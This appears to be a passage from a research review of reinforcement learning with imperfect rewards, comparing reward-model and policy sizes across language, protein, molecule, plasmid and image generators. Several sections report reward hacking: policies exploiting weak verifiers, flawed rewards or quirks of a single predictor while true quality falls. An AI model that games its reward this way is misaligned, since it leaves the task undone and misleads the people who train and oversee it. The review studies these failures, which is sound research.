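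Mahmoud and colleagues then trained policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters against the weak verifier. The panel found that the larger policies satisfied more criteria, but exploitation grew by about the same amount at all three sizes, with the share of new credit that was undeserved rising by about 25 percentage points.

Training the larger policy also took more compute, with the 32-billion-parameter run using about 3,100 GPU-hours and the 7-billion-parameter run roughly 580, even though the larger run had fewer steps. The strong verifier takes much more compute to run than the weak one, but without a figure for the difference, we can't tell whether extra compute is better used on the verifier or the policy. No one trained the larger policies with the strong verifier, so it is unclear how much the two improvements would achieve together.

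Size is a poor predictor of which policies will exploit a reward. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight instruction-tuned models learned to exploit the same flawed reward during RL, one with 3 billion parameters and a programming model with 7 billion. Models that had not learned the exploit could become vulnerable if they were trained before RL to imitate examples that included it. This fits the finding of Egashira and colleagues that the harm done by a loophole depends on what the base policy already tends to produce.

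### Judges and policies of several sizes

Raychev and colleagues ran the most useful experiment for deciding between a larger reward model and a larger policy. They trained Qwen3 policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write short stories, using Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as reward models.

Raychev and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter judge as a substitute for the true reward. It had been trained on votes on stories posted to Reddit, and agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They used it to label about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, then trained smaller judges on those labels, with two kinds at each size. *Answer-only* judges were trained by imitation to name the better story immediately. *Reasoning* judges wrote out their reasoning first, and were trained by RL with a reward for correct verdicts.

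During policy training, the policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders. If the two verdicts contradicted each other, the pair was dropped. The remaining pairs went into a DPO update, after which the policy wrote new stories. The 32-billion-parameter judge compared stories from snapshots taken every ten steps, and these comparisons gave each snapshot an Elo rating. As in chess, a rating gap of D means that the higher-rated side should win a comparison with probability

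1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A gap of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time, and a gap of 200 to 76%.

#### The more accurate judges taught less well

On labelled pairs of human-written stories, the reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges at every size. But policies trained with the answer-only judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. Their average lead was 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. The exception was the smallest policy, which peaked at 1048 with a reasoning judge and 1013 with an answer-only judge. Five of the eight differences were clearly larger than the uncertainty in the ratings, though that uncertainty does not include variation between training runs.

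Accuracy also did not reliably predict policy quality among judges of the same kind. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version from step 250 produced a better policy than the version from step 300, even though it was right on fewer of the test pairs (79.2% against 82.3%).

Reasoning judges may be less reliable on stories unlike those they were trained on. In one run where the policy and its reasoning judge each had 4 billion parameters, the policy's rating from that judge rose by 163 points between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from the 32-billion-parameter judge fell by 301. This is over-optimisation, but it doesn't show that reasoning caused it, because the two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained.

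The reversal might also be partly an artefact of the evaluator. The 32-billion-parameter judge is an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may have the same biases as the answer-only judges. When a larger Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose the story from the policy trained with an answer-only judge in 42, which is close to chance. A policy could also get high ratings while its stories become less varied. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only snapshot began with the same line.

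#### When policies of different sizes peaked

With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, larger policies peaked earlier. The two smallest policies were still near their best when training ended after about 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320. The 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak, around step 130.

The largest policy may have found the judge's weaknesses sooner. This can't be a general effect of policy size, because the same 8-billion-parameter model peaked at step 450 with an answer-only 4-billion-parameter judge. Steps are also a rough measure of optimisation, since policies of different sizes may move different distances in the same number of steps. Whatever the cause, a training length chosen on a small policy may be far too long for a larger one with the same judge.

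### Where to spend on the next increase in size

The ratings allow a direct comparison between enlarging the policy and enlarging the judge. The table gives the average of each run's five best snapshots, starting from a policy and a judge with 4 billion parameters each:

| Policy | Judge | Elo with answer-only judge | Elo with reasoning judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 1467 | about 1326 |
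| 8 billion | 4 billion | 1645 | 1402 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 1513 | 1488 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 1630 | 1437 |

With answer-only judges, doubling the policy's size added 178 points, while doubling the judge's size added only 46. In head-to-head comparisons with the starting combination, the larger policy should win 74% of the time and the policy trained with the doubled judge 57%. Increasing the judge to 14 billion parameters, 3.5 times its original size, added 163 points, nearly as much as doubling the policy.

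With reasoning judges, the order was reversed, and doubling the size of the judge added about 162 points, compared with about 76 for doubling the size of the policy. Both options total 12 billion parameters, so a rule based on parameter counts would be wrong for one of the two types of judge.

The table's ratings measure story quality after RL, so the larger policy's apparent advantage with answer-only judges probably includes a lead it had before RL began. If the 8-billion-parameter model started 150 points ahead, for example, RL improved it by only 28 points more than it improved the smaller model, which is less than the benefit of doubling the judge's size.

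#### Counting the cost

A parameter in the judge also requires a different amount of computation from a parameter in the policy. Processing one word takes computation roughly proportional to a model's parameter count, and a training update takes about three times as much as reading the same text. For each pair of stories, the policy generates both and is trained on them, and a frozen copy of the original policy reads them for the DPO loss. An answer-only judge reads both stories twice, once in each order, and generates almost no text.

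Counting one story read by a model with 1 billion parameters as one unit, each pair costs about 10 units per billion policy parameters: 2 for writing, 2 for the frozen copy and 6 for the update. It costs about 4 units per billion judge parameters. The totals are then:

| Policy | Judge | Training cost per pair | Elo gained over the first row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 56 | – |
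| 8 billion | 4 billion | 96 | 178 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 72 | 46 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 96 | 163 |

By this estimate, doubling the policy's size and enlarging the judge to 14 billion parameters require the same training compute and give almost the same improvement. The estimate is rough because it leaves out the compute used to train the judge, and because generating text one word at a time usually takes longer than the amount of computation suggests. Reasoning judges would also need far more compute than answer-only ones, because they write a long explanation for each verdict.

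After training, the developer no longer needs the judge but has to run the policy for every user. The 4-billion-parameter policy trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge needs about half as much computation per story as the 8-billion-parameter policy. It is only 15 points behind, so the larger policy should beat it 52% of the time. A developer who expects heavy use would probably choose the smaller policy and the larger judge, while one who needs only a few thousand stories would have little reason to prefer either combination.

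#### Why the comparison leaves the question open

This comparison included only one run for each combination of sizes and judge type it tested, and many combinations are missing. No run paired the 8-billion-parameter policy with the 14-billion-parameter judge, so it is unknown whether the two improvements add up. Increasing the answer-only judge from 8 to 14 billion parameters added 117 points, more than twice the gain from 4 to 8 billion, even though the latter was a larger proportional increase. The small gain from 4 to 8 billion could be due to bad luck in one run.

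Raychev and colleagues also fitted all 16 runs with a formula that adds a fixed number of points for each doubling of model size. With answer-only judges, the estimated gain is 176 points for doubling the policy and 136 for doubling the judge. With reasoning judges, the estimates are 119 and 116. The formula fits the ratings closely, but it has six adjustable numbers for only 16 runs. Its estimate for doubling an answer-only judge is also three times the increase observed between 4 and 8 billion parameters, so the formula summarizes these runs but is not a reliable guide to new ones.

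Changing the type of judge can improve a reward without making the judge larger. Replacing a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge with an answer-only judge of the same size raised the rating by 141 points for the 4-billion-parameter policy and by 243 points for the 8-billion-parameter policy. The answer-only judge also took less compute to run. If these differences reflect quality and not just the evaluator's preferences, changing the type of judge helped about as much as doubling the size of the policy.

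The experiment provides no evidence about how calibration affects training, because the judges gave only a verdict for each pair, without a probability.

### What makes a policy learn from a weak reward

A policy can be improved without making it larger. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph problems. They weakened the supervision by using very few training problems, giving wrong reference answers, or replacing the answer check with a signal from the model itself. For each model, they kept only problems it solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, so every policy had some successes to learn from.

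The wrong reference answers were the model's own most frequent mistakes on each problem. Such errors are harsh because they reward something the policy already tends to do. With 30% of the answers wrong, most policies still did about as well as with correct ones. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong, while Llama models got worse at 50%. Qwen models also got worse at 50% on graph problems, which are rare in pretraining data, so the model family alone doesn't explain the difference.

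Most policies failed when the reward came from the model itself. Rewarding the model's confidence in its answer led to collapse in every setting. Rewarding agreement with its most common answer helped only models with extra mathematical pretraining, and at least one of the others learned to give the same answer every time.

Rahman and colleagues found that slower progress in the training reward went with better generalisation. Trained on just eight mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model took 302 steps to come within 1% of its highest training reward, and by then it had gained 29.7 points on MATH-500. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model took 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. The Llama model seems to have memorised the training answers, and its larger size did not help it learn anything more general.

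A developer can observe this only during training, so the researchers also looked for a property that predicts success beforehand. They asked a language model whether the reasoning in each correct answer supported the answer, a property they call *faithfulness*. On mathematics, Llama's correct answers were much less faithful than Qwen's. The variety of a model's answers did not predict success, since Llama's answers were more varied than Qwen's.

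Faithfulness was a less useful predictor in the other two subjects. On science, all the models scored highly, and on graph problems Llama scored about as well as Qwen. The variety of each model's faithful answers matched the results better. But Rahman and colleagues arrived at this combined measure after simpler ones had failed, and they had only a few models to test it on, so it needs to be tested on new models before anyone relies on it.

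Their stronger evidence comes from changing one model before RL. They took a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model and further pretrained one version on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They trained both versions to imitate solutions to the same 43,500 problems, either with the full reasoning or with only the final solution. They then ran RL with eight problems, with 70% wrong answers, and with the most-common-answer reward.

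The version with both further pretraining and full reasoning did best in all three settings. The ordinary instruction-tuned Llama model, trained with the same RL methods, did not improve in any of them. Full reasoning without further pretraining brought modest gains in the eight-problem and most-common-answer settings, but none in the setting with 70% wrong answers. Further pretraining without full reasoning brought modest gains only in the wrong-answer setting. Training on full reasoning also made the model's answers more faithful and slowed the rise of its training reward, as expected from the explanation.

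These results are the clearest exception to the advice to improve the reward first. With an equally bad reward and a model of the same size, RL succeeded after better preparation where it had previously failed. Rahman and colleagues therefore advise developers to put resources into training before RL, rather than longer RL, when weak supervision fails.

However, the preparation itself required accurate supervision. The model imitated reasoning only from solutions with correct final answers, so it got reliable information about correctness from the examples instead of the reward. With correct answers to 43,500 problems, a developer could also have run RL on those problems with an accurate reward. Rahman and colleagues did not compare these two uses of the data, or compare the cost of 52 billion tokens of further pretraining with the cost of correcting the wrong answers.

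## Evidence from generators of proteins, molecules and images

Laboratories can measure how well a protein or drug molecule works, and simulations can calculate some molecular properties from physics. The true reward is therefore a physical quantity, unlike the quality of a story. But measurement is slow, and RL can need tens of thousands of scores, so developers usually train against a fast predictor and, if they have the resources, measure a few of the final designs.

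A generator trained only to imitate its data seldom gives designers what they want. *Reinforcement Learning Guides Generative Protein Language Models* (2024) explains that a protein generator tends to reproduce the typical properties of its training data, including how active the proteins are. RL can shift it towards more active or more stable proteins if the reward reflects those properties. Uehara and colleagues warn that biologists often have to learn the reward from a fixed set of past measurements. These cover a small part of the possible designs, so a policy can easily move to designs for which the reward model has no relevant data.

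### The protein study behind the advice

The advice to refine the reward before enlarging the policy comes from Cao and colleagues, who applied RL to four problems in protein design:

- *Inverse folding* means finding a sequence of amino acids that folds into a given shape. The policy was InstructPLM, with 7 billion parameters. Another model, ESMFold, predicted the shape of each sequence, and the reward was the similarity between the predicted and target shapes.
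- *Antimicrobial peptides* are short proteins that stop bacteria from growing. The policy had 6.4 billion parameters, and the reward came from a classifier that estimates whether a peptide is active.
- The *kinase* task was to make a bacterial signalling protein, PhoQ, more active by changing a few of its amino acids. Earlier experimenters had measured 140,517 of the 160,000 possible variants at four positions, so the reward was the measured activity. The policy used ESM-2, a protein language model.
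- The *antibody* task was to change the parts of an antibody that grip its target. The reward was a predicted change in binding strength.

RL generally made good designs more common in small samples. In the kinase task, the highest activity among the sampled variants rose from 70 to 133. But the trained policy did better only when each policy had one or two attempts. The base policy did better by the fourth attempt and still did better at 128, a reversal like the one Yue and colleagues found in mathematics.

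Cao and colleagues also counted how many test cases each policy could handle at all. In inverse folding and the kinase task, a case counted if at least one of many samples succeeded. In the other two, it counted if the policy gave a known sequence a high enough probability. Their counts imply these totals:

| Task | Test cases | Handled before RL | Handled after RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inverse folding | 1,120 | 912 | 900 |
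| Antimicrobial peptides | 350 | 339 | 297 |
| Kinase | 400 | 360 | 268 |
| Antibodies | 16 | 12 | 10 |

Cao and colleagues probably swapped the two inverse-folding counts shown in the first row. They report that RL gained 9 cases and lost 21, a ratio of 0.43, but they give the ratio as 2.33 and write that gains outnumbered losses. In the other three tasks, the policy's range clearly shrank.

#### Three factors and four results

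Cao and colleagues conclude that task difficulty, reward accuracy and policy capacity jointly determine how much RL helps. They inferred the factors' roles by comparing tasks that each had their own policy, reward and data, and the training algorithms differed too. They did not vary any of the three factors while holding the others fixed. Four results are too few to infer the factors' roles this way, because even a simple formula with a constant and one weight per factor has four adjustable numbers and could fit any four results perfectly.

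The comparison between tasks doesn't clearly favour the advice either. The kinase reward consisted of real measurements, yet the number of cases the kinase policy could handle fell by about a quarter, the largest net fall of the four. Cao and colleagues blame a weak policy and call for a stronger one, which would fit the premise that capacity becomes the limit once the reward is accurate. But they didn't try a stronger policy, and they trained this one without a KL penalty or any bonus for varied outputs, which could explain the fall just as well.

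Cao and colleagues take GRPO's better results than PPO and DPO in the peptide task as a sign that policy capacity matters. All three algorithms started from the same policy, so its capacity can't explain the difference. In the antibody task, RL did well in two of the four regions it was allowed to change and poorly in the other two. They blame both an inaccurate reward and a poor starting policy, but they tested only one combination of reward and policy, so their results can't show which mattered more.

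The accuracy of the rewards is also hard to compare. The antibody predictor had a rank correlation of 0.47 with measured binding changes, which corresponds to ranking about two pairs in three correctly. The peptide classifier was 96% accurate, but its other scores imply that only about one test peptide in twenty was active, so a classifier that rejected every peptide would have been about 95% accurate. Of the peptides that the peptide classifier labelled active, 62% were active.

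Cao and colleagues mention calibration only in their definition of reward accuracy. They report how well their predictors classify and rank, but they do not measure calibration or compare policies trained before and after recalibration. Their study is a reasonable source for the hypothesis that improving the reward should come first, but it does not test that hypothesis.

To isolate the effect of each factor, *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (Fesser, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the underlying language model and the amount of each kind of training, one at a time, across more than 100 models that answer questions about DNA, RNA and proteins. These models predict things such as a protein's function and do not design new proteins. Supervised training kept improving results on familiar kinds of problem, but accuracy on unfamiliar kinds peaked early and then fell, in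 one DNA setting from about 73% to 68%. RL from a strong supervised model improved results on both kinds, and further pretraining on biological text made RL more effective. The state of the policy before RL therefore mattered with the task and reward held fixed.

### Molecules that please only one predictor

Drug designers often train a predictor on a few hundred tested molecules and then search for new molecules with high predicted activity. Renz and colleagues tested this practice in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, using three public datasets on the protein targets EGFR, JAK2 and DRD2. They split each dataset in half and trained three predictors of the same type. They trained the first on one half and used it as the reward. They trained the second on the same half with a different random seed, and the third on the other half.

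The reward predictor's scores rose throughout the search, while the other two predictors' scores levelled off much lower and sometimes fell. If high scores reflected real activity, all three predictors should have scored the new molecules highly. The same divergence occurred with a neural network, a genetic algorithm and a swarm-based search, so it is not specific to RL. Renz and colleagues concluded that the searches had exploited quirks of a single predictor. They suggested stopping when the other two predictors' scores stop rising, although this means setting aside data that could have improved the reward.

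Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, offered a different explanation. They held back a tenth of each dataset, added close chemical relatives of those molecules, and found that the predictors already disagreed about them. On EGFR, the reward predictor gave its highest-scoring held-out molecules between 0.5 and 0.6, but the predictor trained on the other half of the data gave the same molecules less than 0.2. A search that found only ordinary molecules with high scores would therefore also have produced a gap between the two predictors' scores.

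The simple model of independent noise predicts this, since a second predictor with different errors will give the selected molecules lower scores. Langevin and colleagues used the original disagreement between the predictors to calculate the expected range of control scores, and the scores during the searches did not fall below that range. They then built new tasks in which the predictors agreed from the start, and the failure did not appear.

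They acknowledge that the searches may still have exploited quirks. Their test could easily have missed this because the data were sparse. The EGFR dataset had only 40 active molecules, so a tenth of it would contain about four before the relatives were added.

Both explanations imply that the predictor needs improving, but they differ on whether a developer could know this before running the search. If Langevin and colleagues are right, testing the predictor on held-out molecules would reveal the problem, whereas under Renz and colleagues' explanation a predictor could pass that test and still mislead the search. The experiment can't show how active the new molecules are, because the control scores also come from predictors trained on the same small datasets.

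A predictor can also be accurate about activity but ignore whether a molecule is easy to make. Gao and Coley (2020), in *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models*, used synthesis-planning software to check the output of leading generators and found that chemists could not readily make many of the proposed molecules. More activity data would not fix this, because the reward also needs a term for synthesizability.

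### Rewards from physics

A reward calculated from physics avoids the shortage of data, and its accuracy depends mainly on how much computation the developer can use. *Guiding Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning for Stable Molecule Generation* (Zhou, An and colleagues, 2025) compared three such rewards on the same policy, EDM, a diffusion model of small molecules.

The crudest reward was 1 if every atom had the right number of chemical bonds and 0 otherwise. The other two depended on the forces on the atoms, which should be close to zero when a molecule has settled into a stable shape. One estimated the forces with a fast approximation called xTB. The other used density functional theory (DFT), a more accurate and much slower quantum-mechanical method. Each training run used about 51,200 molecules. The results were:

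| Reward | Molecules with correct bonds | Chemically valid | Valid and unique | New among valid and unique |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base policy) | 82.0% | 91.9% | 90.7% | 65.7% |
| Bond count | 96.5% | 99.0% | 87.7% | 57.7% |
| Forces, xTB | 96.5% | 97.0% | 88.6% | 53.6% |
| Forces, DFT | 93.4% | 98.2% | 92.9% | 58.6% |

(Elsewhere Zhou and colleagues give 94.3% in place of 96.5% for xTB, with the same validity.)

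The DFT reward, the most accurate one, did worst on the first measure. But that measure is the same bond count used as the crudest reward, so it favours the policy trained on that reward. Only 95.2% of the real molecules in the dataset pass it, so a policy's higher score of 96.5% does not clearly mean that its molecules are better. The DFT reward also kept more variety, which is some evidence that a more accurate reward is worth the extra computation.

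Zhou and colleagues argue that force-based rewards produce more realistic shapes, but they did not report the DFT forces on the molecules from all three policies, which would be the most useful comparison. Without it, we cannot tell how much true reward was lost by using methods that need less computation. Calculating the DFT rewards took 500 processor cores, compared with 15 for xTB. DFT needed too much computation for a second dataset of larger, drug-like molecules, so they used xTB.

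Further training without RL produced much of the same improvement. Zhou and colleagues also generated 51,200 molecules from the base policy, discarded the invalid ones, and continued ordinary training on the rest. This raised the share with correct bonds from 82.0% to 89.5%, about two thirds of the gain from RL with DFT. It also raised the share of new molecules to 81%, whereas RL reduced that share.

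#### Adding a second reward

Calibration matters most when a developer adds rewards together. Zhou and colleagues combined the xTB reward with a penalty for missing a target value of polarisability, a measure of how easily an electric field distorts a molecule. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the average error was 2.79, no better than the original model's 2.76. Weights of 0.5 and 1 reduced it to 2.29 and 2.31, respectively. The relative scale of two rewards can therefore determine whether one of them has any effect. A developer can set this scale by trial and error, as Zhou and colleagues did, without calibrating either reward. Both the penalty and the errors come from a learned property predictor, so the errors are not an independent check.

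#### What the base policy has to supply

Zhou and colleagues stress that the base policy must produce both good and bad molecules, because RL learns from differences in reward. They found RL most effective when the base policy was of moderate quality.

Their results with three base policies partly support this. With the xTB reward, the weakest policy, EDM, gained most, rising from 82.0% to 94.3% correct molecules. GeoLDM rose from 89.4% to 95.3%, and UniGEM from 89.8% to 91.3%. Room for improvement can't be the whole explanation, because GeoLDM gained about four times as much as UniGEM from almost the same starting point. The three models also have different architectures, and Zhou and colleagues did not measure how much rewards varied across each model's samples.

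### From 4% to 72% valid plasmids

Plasmids are small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into bacteria. A working plasmid needs several parts arranged sensibly, including an origin of replication, where copying starts, and usually a gene for antibiotic resistance. Thiel, Cunningham and Barnes (2026), in *Effects of Structural Reward Shaping on Biophysical Properties in RL-Trained Plasmid Generators*, trained a generator called PlasmidGPT to write whole plasmids.

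The researchers rewarded plasmids for having the right parts, a suitable length and few long repeats, with a bonus for placing the parts of each gene in the correct order. They judged the results with a stricter check, run with separate software, that required exactly one origin of replication, one or two resistance genes and no repeats of 50 or more DNA letters. They generated 4,000 plasmids from eight prompts held out of RL training. The pass rate was 4.3% for the base policy, 11.0% for a version with supervised training, and 71.6% for a version trained from the base policy with GRPO.

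They also measured how often at least one of several samples passed:

| Samples | Base policy | Supervised | RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.3% | 9.8% | 71.6% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 36.3% | 92.7% |
| 16 | 38.8% | 76.3% | 99.0% |
| 64 | 54.5% | 99.3% | 100% |

(The supervised model's single-sample rate differs slightly from 11.0% because these are new samples.)

If the base policy had a 4.3% chance on every prompt, 64 attempts would succeed 94% of the time, rather than the observed 54.5%. It must have had almost no chance on some prompts. RL still did well on most prompts, with pass rates from 14% to 97%, probably because training on some prompts also helped with others.

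The supervised model could produce a valid plasmid for nearly every prompt, but not often. A laboratory that could run the quality check on 64 candidates would have had little need for RL. The comparison also favours RL somewhat, because Thiel and colleagues tuned the GRPO settings but reused the supervised model from earlier work.

With the policy held fixed, the choice of reward greatly affected the pass rate. Removing the bonus for placing parts in the correct order reduced it from 66.9% to 19.8% at one sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random the samples are) and from 78.3% to 44.5% at another. This strongly supports the premise that a better reward can increase the gain from fine-tuning. The quality check does not test the order of parts, so the bonus must have helped indirectly, perhaps by leading the policy towards intact pieces of real plasmids. Removing the penalty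 for repeats, which the check does test, slightly raised the pass rate at the lower temperature, but the plasmids became less varied.

The gain came with a large loss of variety. Diversity fell from 0.96 to 0.60, on a scale where 1 means the plasmids share almost no short stretches of DNA. A sample of real plasmids scored 0.85. Every plasmid that passed had an origin from the same common family, so the 71.6% pass rate is of little use to a biologist who needs a different origin. One prompt already contained 100 letters of such an origin, and the policy usually added a complete copy after it. This created a long repeat, which explains the 14% pass rate on that prompt.

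RL improved some properties outside the reward, bringing the plasmids' predicted folding energy and mix of three-letter sequences close to those of real plasmids. Supervised training did the same, so the improvement is not specific to RL, but it does make it less likely that the policy scored well by generating unrealistic DNA.

### How few designs reach a laboratory

None of the RL studies described here made and tested its new designs. Thiel and colleagues relied on software, although their laboratory had previously tested a few plasmids that passed the same quality check. Cao and colleagues looked up real measurements for the kinase, but those measurements were also the reward. For one antibody, they recalculated binding with FoldX, a program not used in training. The recalculation also showed an overall improvement, although fewer of the designs had very low energy. They ran no such check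 on their peptides. For inverse folding, the same model supplied the reward and predicted the final shapes, although the designs also became more similar to natural sequences.

The main advantage of these fields is that the true reward can be measured, but researchers have largely not used it. Published gains mostly show that a policy scored well on one program, and sometimes on a second. Two programs can share a mistake, for instance if they rely on the same databases. Some teams have begun to use laboratory results in training. Blalock, Seshadri and Romero, in *Functional Alignment of Protein Language Models via Reinforcement Learning with Experimental Feedback*, used experimental feedback to steer protein generators towards functions beyond those that occur in nature.

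### Larger reward models for images and video

For images, the true reward is human judgement, which developers can collect for a final comparison. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) did so at ByteDance in *RewardDance*, the largest study of reward model size for image and video generators. They trained reward models with 1 to 26 billion parameters. Given two images for the same prompt, each model answered whether one was better than the other, and the reward was the probability it assigned to "yes". During RL, the comparison image was one of the best of several that the original generator had produced for the prompt.

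Human evaluators then checked whether the images contained what the prompts described. The table gives their scores out of 100 for two generators, along with each reward model's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of image pairs:

| Reward model | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 64.7% | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
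| 2 billion | 69.4% | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 65.4% | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 74.9% | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 78.4% | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

Larger reward models led to better images in almost every case. For Seedream, the largest gave a gain of 10.7 points and the smallest 0.8. In video, people's net preference for the tuned generator over the original rose from 28% to 49% with larger reward models. Larger reward models also helped without RL, when Wu and colleagues left Seedream unchanged and used the reward only to select promising images during generation. Scores then rose from 75.1 to 80.5.

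This is some of the best evidence that a better reward raises the gain, because people judged the results and the generator stayed the same. The evidence about which accuracy test better predicts results after RL is much weaker. Wu and colleagues favor accuracy on unfamiliar images. For Seedream, its correlation with the human scores is 0.89, compared with 0.82 for accuracy on familiar images. For FLUX, however, the correlation is 0.75 for unfamiliar images and 0.88 for familiar ones. With only five reward models, these correlations can't establish which test is better.

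The reward could also be improved without a larger model. Adding written explanations to the training data of the 8-billion-parameter reward model raised Seedream's score from 81.6 to 83.6, more than half the gain from the 26-billion-parameter model. Seedream also scored higher when the comparison images were the best two of 16 (83.6) than when they were the worst two (80.6).

#### A smaller generator with the same reward models

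Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Seedream Lite, which has about a fifth as many parameters as the full generator. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter reward model with the largest one raised Seedream Lite's score by 1.8 points, from 65.5 to 67.3, compared with a gain of 3.2 points for the full generator. They conclude that larger generators need larger reward models to reach their potential.

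The same numbers are also evidence against spending on the reward model first. Even after RL with the largest reward model, Lite scored 6.8 points below the full generator before any RL. A developer who wanted the best images would have chosen the full generator, even without a reward model. This is consistent with the premise that a larger policy doesn't change the cap on gain, because most of the full generator's lead probably existed before RL. Wu and colleagues do not give Lite's score before RL or compare the costs of the two options.

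#### Reading resistance from reward variance

Wu and colleagues also claim that large reward models resist over-optimisation, based on how much the reward varied late in training. Rewards from the 1- and 2-billion-parameter reward models soon converged to nearly the same value, while those from the largest stayed widely spread. They reason that a policy that has found a loophole will use it for every prompt, so its images become uniform and all earn a similar high reward. A wide spread would then mean that the policy is still producing varied images and is not exploiting a loophole.

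The inference is plausible but indirect. A policy that actually satisfied every prompt would also earn uniformly high rewards, and a policy with a loophole that works on only some prompts would earn varied rewards.

The form of the reward creates a further problem, because a probability can't exceed 1 and rewards bunch together as they approach it. If a reward model's internal scores spread one unit either side of their average, the probabilities run from 27% to 73% when the average is 0, but only from 95% to 99% when it is 4. The images differ as much in both cases. A smaller reward model might therefore show less variance simply because it gives high scores more easily. Razin and colleagues also showed that high variance can speed up learning under policy gradient methods, so it may accompany better results for reasons unrelated to loopholes.

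Wu and colleagues' results show that small reward models bring smaller gains, which is not the same as over-optimisation. They report human scores for the finished generators, and none is below the starting score. Direct evidence of over-optimisation would be human ratings, collected at several points in training, that fell while the reward from the small reward models rose.

### Over-optimisation in fast image generators

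In *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example. They studied generators that produce an image in one to four steps, where ordinary diffusion models take many. The two rewards were a learned aesthetic score and how small the image's JPEG file is, which can be measured exactly but is a poor guide to quality. They checked for damage with a measure of how varied the images were and with ImageReward, a separate model of human preferences.

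With four-step generation, a version of GRPO raised both target rewards, but the ImageReward score and the variety of the images fell substantially. The JPEG reward had no measurement error, so in that case the fall came from the choice of what to reward, and calibration or extra data could not have prevented it.

Shin and colleagues reduced the damage without changing the reward. Their generators turn random noise z into an image g(z). They froze the generator and trained a small policy to choose the noise, aiming for noise with probability proportional to

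p(z) exp(r(g(z))/β)

where p(z) is the usual distribution of the noise. Passing this noise through the frozen generator gives exactly the closed-form optimum described earlier. In principle, then, training the generator directly with the same KL penalty leads to the same images. In practice, the noise policy reached high rewards with less loss of ImageReward score and variety. Shin and colleagues suspect that changing the generator's own parameters destroys some of what it learned in pretraining.

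If so, part of the damage that developers attribute to a bad reward comes from how they update the policy. The experiment measured quality with another learned model, so human raters might see a smaller difference. But with the same reward and pretrained generator, restricting what training could change still gave a better result.

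## What repairing the reward has gained

An experimenter can measure the effect of a better reward by training the same policy twice and changing only the reward. Most such experiments repair the programs that check answers to math problems. The gains from these repairs are mostly small, and the most accurate checker doesn't always train the best policy.

### Rechecking rejected answers

Programs that compare an answer with a key seldom accept wrong answers, but they often reject right ones. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, asked two language models to re-examine 226,000 answers that a widely used checker had rejected. The two models agreed that 38.5% of these answers were right. For example, the checker rejected "stopped" when the key was that a stopped clock shows the correct time more often, and it rejected 84/13, which rounds to 6.46, when the key was 6.46.

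These mistakes hurt training under GRPO, which learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails. Early in training, the checker marked every answer wrong for 50% of the prompts, while the language models did so for only 35%.

TinyV is a model with 1.5 billion parameters that Xu and colleagues trained to spot such mistakes. It examines only the answers that the checker rejects, so it adds just 6% to the time of a training step. (A version that wrote out its reasoning first worked about as well, but training took 54 hours instead of 19.) They trained two 7-billion-parameter policies with and without it:

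| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, checker only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, checker only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

The average gains are 2.6 and 2.8 points, but they come largely from HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues built from questions that the checker tends to misjudge. Without that test, the gains are 0.2 and 1.6 points. Xu and colleagues also trained on 5,000 questions chosen because the checker had misjudged answers to them, so training on a more typical set would probably produce smaller gains. But the old checker graded the other three tests, and it may have hidden some of the improvement by rejecting right answers.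 Gupta and Joshi add that Xu and colleagues did not report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a similar arrangement with an ordinary training set. The second checker was an existing 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Qwen2.5-7B started with an average of 41.0% on six mathematics tests. Training with the rule-based checker alone raised this to 55.0%, and adding the second checker raised it to 57.3%. The extra 2.3 points took 25.7% more training time, and the gap did not close as training went on. An earlier project had reached 53.2% from the same starting model with a tenth as many problems, and easier ones, so the larger and harder training set added less (1.8 points) than the second checker did.

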